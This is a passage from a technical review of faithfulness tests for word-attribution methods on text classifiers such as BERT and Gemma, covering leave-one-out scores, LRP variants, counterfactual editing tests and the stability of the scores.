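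They also report how often an explanation was significantly better than random for a BERT classifier. On SST-2, the figure was 11.4 per cent of texts for LIME and zero for the other three methods, including Integrated Gradients. The zeros probably overstate how badly those methods did. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the correction for multiple tests covers all 500 texts at the stated level of 0.10, no text can be significant unless at least 50 reach this minimum, so the result is either zero or at least 10 per cent.

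Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two removal rules and a random baseline, and treating disagreement between the rules as real uncertainty about the explanation. Their experiments did not include leave-one-out and removed 80 per cent of each text, so the gaps they found between rules don't show how much leave-one-out scores would differ under the same two rules.

### Leave-one-out as the reference

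Some researchers use leave-one-out to judge other attribution methods. You et al. used it to test two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP also passes part of the output back through them. The team fine-tuned BERT on SST and IMDB and calculated leave-one-out scores by hiding each token with an attention mask.

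The table shows each method's average correlation with leave-one-out and its result in a test that removes words cumulatively. The test result is the gap between removing the least important words first and removing the most important first, so higher is better.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
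| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

You et al. suggest that AttnLRP's treatment of softmax explains much of its lower correlation on SST. AttnLRP approximates softmax by its slope at the original text. When a layer spreads its attention evenly, this slope may contain little information about any one token, even if removing the token would change the output considerably. Applying the constant-weight rule to a single layer helped most when that layer was in the middle or later part of the model.

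The removal test shows a limit of using leave-one-out as a reference. Both versions of LRP did better than the leave-one-out scores they were supposed to approximate, slightly on SST and by a factor of about two on IMDB. This fits the earlier example of "great" and "superb". No method can beat leave-one-out at choosing a single word to remove when the test and the scores use the same removal rule. But long reviews often repeat their evidence, and leave-one-out scores don't show which words to remove together. A method that disagrees with leave-one-out on such texts is not necessarily worse.

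Agreement with leave-one-out is still the right test for a method that quickly approximates the effects of single removals. For that test, the reference scores should use the removal rule the user cares about. You et al. acknowledge that their masking may itself create unfamiliar inputs, and a method that matched the reference scores perfectly would also reproduce any effect of those inputs.

### Rewriting the important words

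Another way to avoid damaged text is to have a second model rewrite the high-scored words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, designed such a test for autoregressive language models. It works as follows:

1. Score the words for the predicted label against the second most likely label.
2. Hide the top 10 per cent and have an editor model fill the gaps so that the text fits the second label.
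3. If the prediction doesn't change, hide another 10 per cent and try again, up to a limit of 50 per cent.

A better attribution method should require hiding fewer words. The editors were language models that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained to restore hidden words in texts with a given label.

They first checked whether the edited SST-2 texts were out-of-distribution for the model under test, Gemma-2b. A text counted as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99 per cent of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned Gemma, between 20 and 81 per cent of texts with words erased were out-of-distribution, depending on which attribution method had chosen the words. The share was at least 97 per cent when unknown tokens replaced the words, and between 1 and 11 per cent with the editors. For a Gemma model fine-tuned on the task, the share was below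 3 per cent under every rule. Fine-tuning therefore seems to matter more here than the choice of rule, although a probable text can still get an unreliable label.

The main test on the fine-tuned model included a form of leave-one-out called erasure, which sets one token's vector to zero. The table gives the average percentage of words hidden, as a range across three editors. Texts whose label never changed are counted as 50%.

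| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 33.4–36.6 | 32.7–34.4 | 42.0–43.0 |
| Gradient size | 32.2–34.8 | 29.1–32.4 | 42.9–45.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.7–45.8 | 42.5–44.3 | 43.8–46.7 |
| Random words | 44.3–46.0 | 42.7–43.8 | 44.0–46.0 |

Gradient size is the sum of the absolute values of each token's gradient. Erasure beats random selection clearly on the two sentiment datasets but only slightly on AG News. Because the editors write new words instead of zeroing the old ones, erasure has no built-in advantage in this test. This makes the result better evidence for removal scores than a good result on the Deletion metric. However, erasure here uses zero vectors, and plain deletion could do better or worse.

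The test also depends on how easily the editor can use each gap. In "the film is good", hiding "good" lets the editor write "bad", and hiding "is" lets it write "isn't". Both edits could change the label, even if the classifier's original prediction didn't depend on "is". Some words may therefore do well on the test because it is easy to add new evidence in their positions.

### Small changes to the text

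A useful explanation should not change completely when someone corrects a comma. For leave-one-out, we can relate the stability of the scores to that of the classifier. Let x and x′ be two versions of a text, with a small difference outside word i. The change in the word's score is

aᵢ − a′ᵢ = [f(x) − f(x′)] − [f(x₋ᵢ) − f(x′₋ᵢ)]

If the small difference changes the classifier's probability by at most δ, both for the full text and for every shortened one, then no score changes by more than 2δ. The gap between two words' scores depends only on the two shortened texts, so it also changes by at most 2δ, and the words can swap places only if their scores were at most 2δ apart. With δ = 0.02, words that score 0.35 and 0.10 keep their order, but words that score 0.03 and 0.01 may swap.

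Leave-one-out scores are therefore unstable only when the classifier responds strongly to the small change in at least one of these texts. If its output for the full text shifts sharply, the prediction itself is unstable, and the scores should change too. If only its outputs for the shortened texts shift sharply, a user would see a steady prediction with an explanation that keeps changing. Reporting the change in f(x) beside the change in the scores distinguishes the two cases.

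Test results can be unstable too. Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-2 the SST-2 task in five wordings, and the win rate of its attention scores ranged from 43.4 to 72.7 per cent. GPT-2 classified only 52 per cent of the reviews correctly with the wording that produced the highest win rate. The win rate also depended on how many tokens the test kept. On German texts, GPT-2's attention scores did worse than random when the test kept a tenth of the tokens (a win rate of 47.2 per cent) and better than random when it kept half (66.6 per cent).
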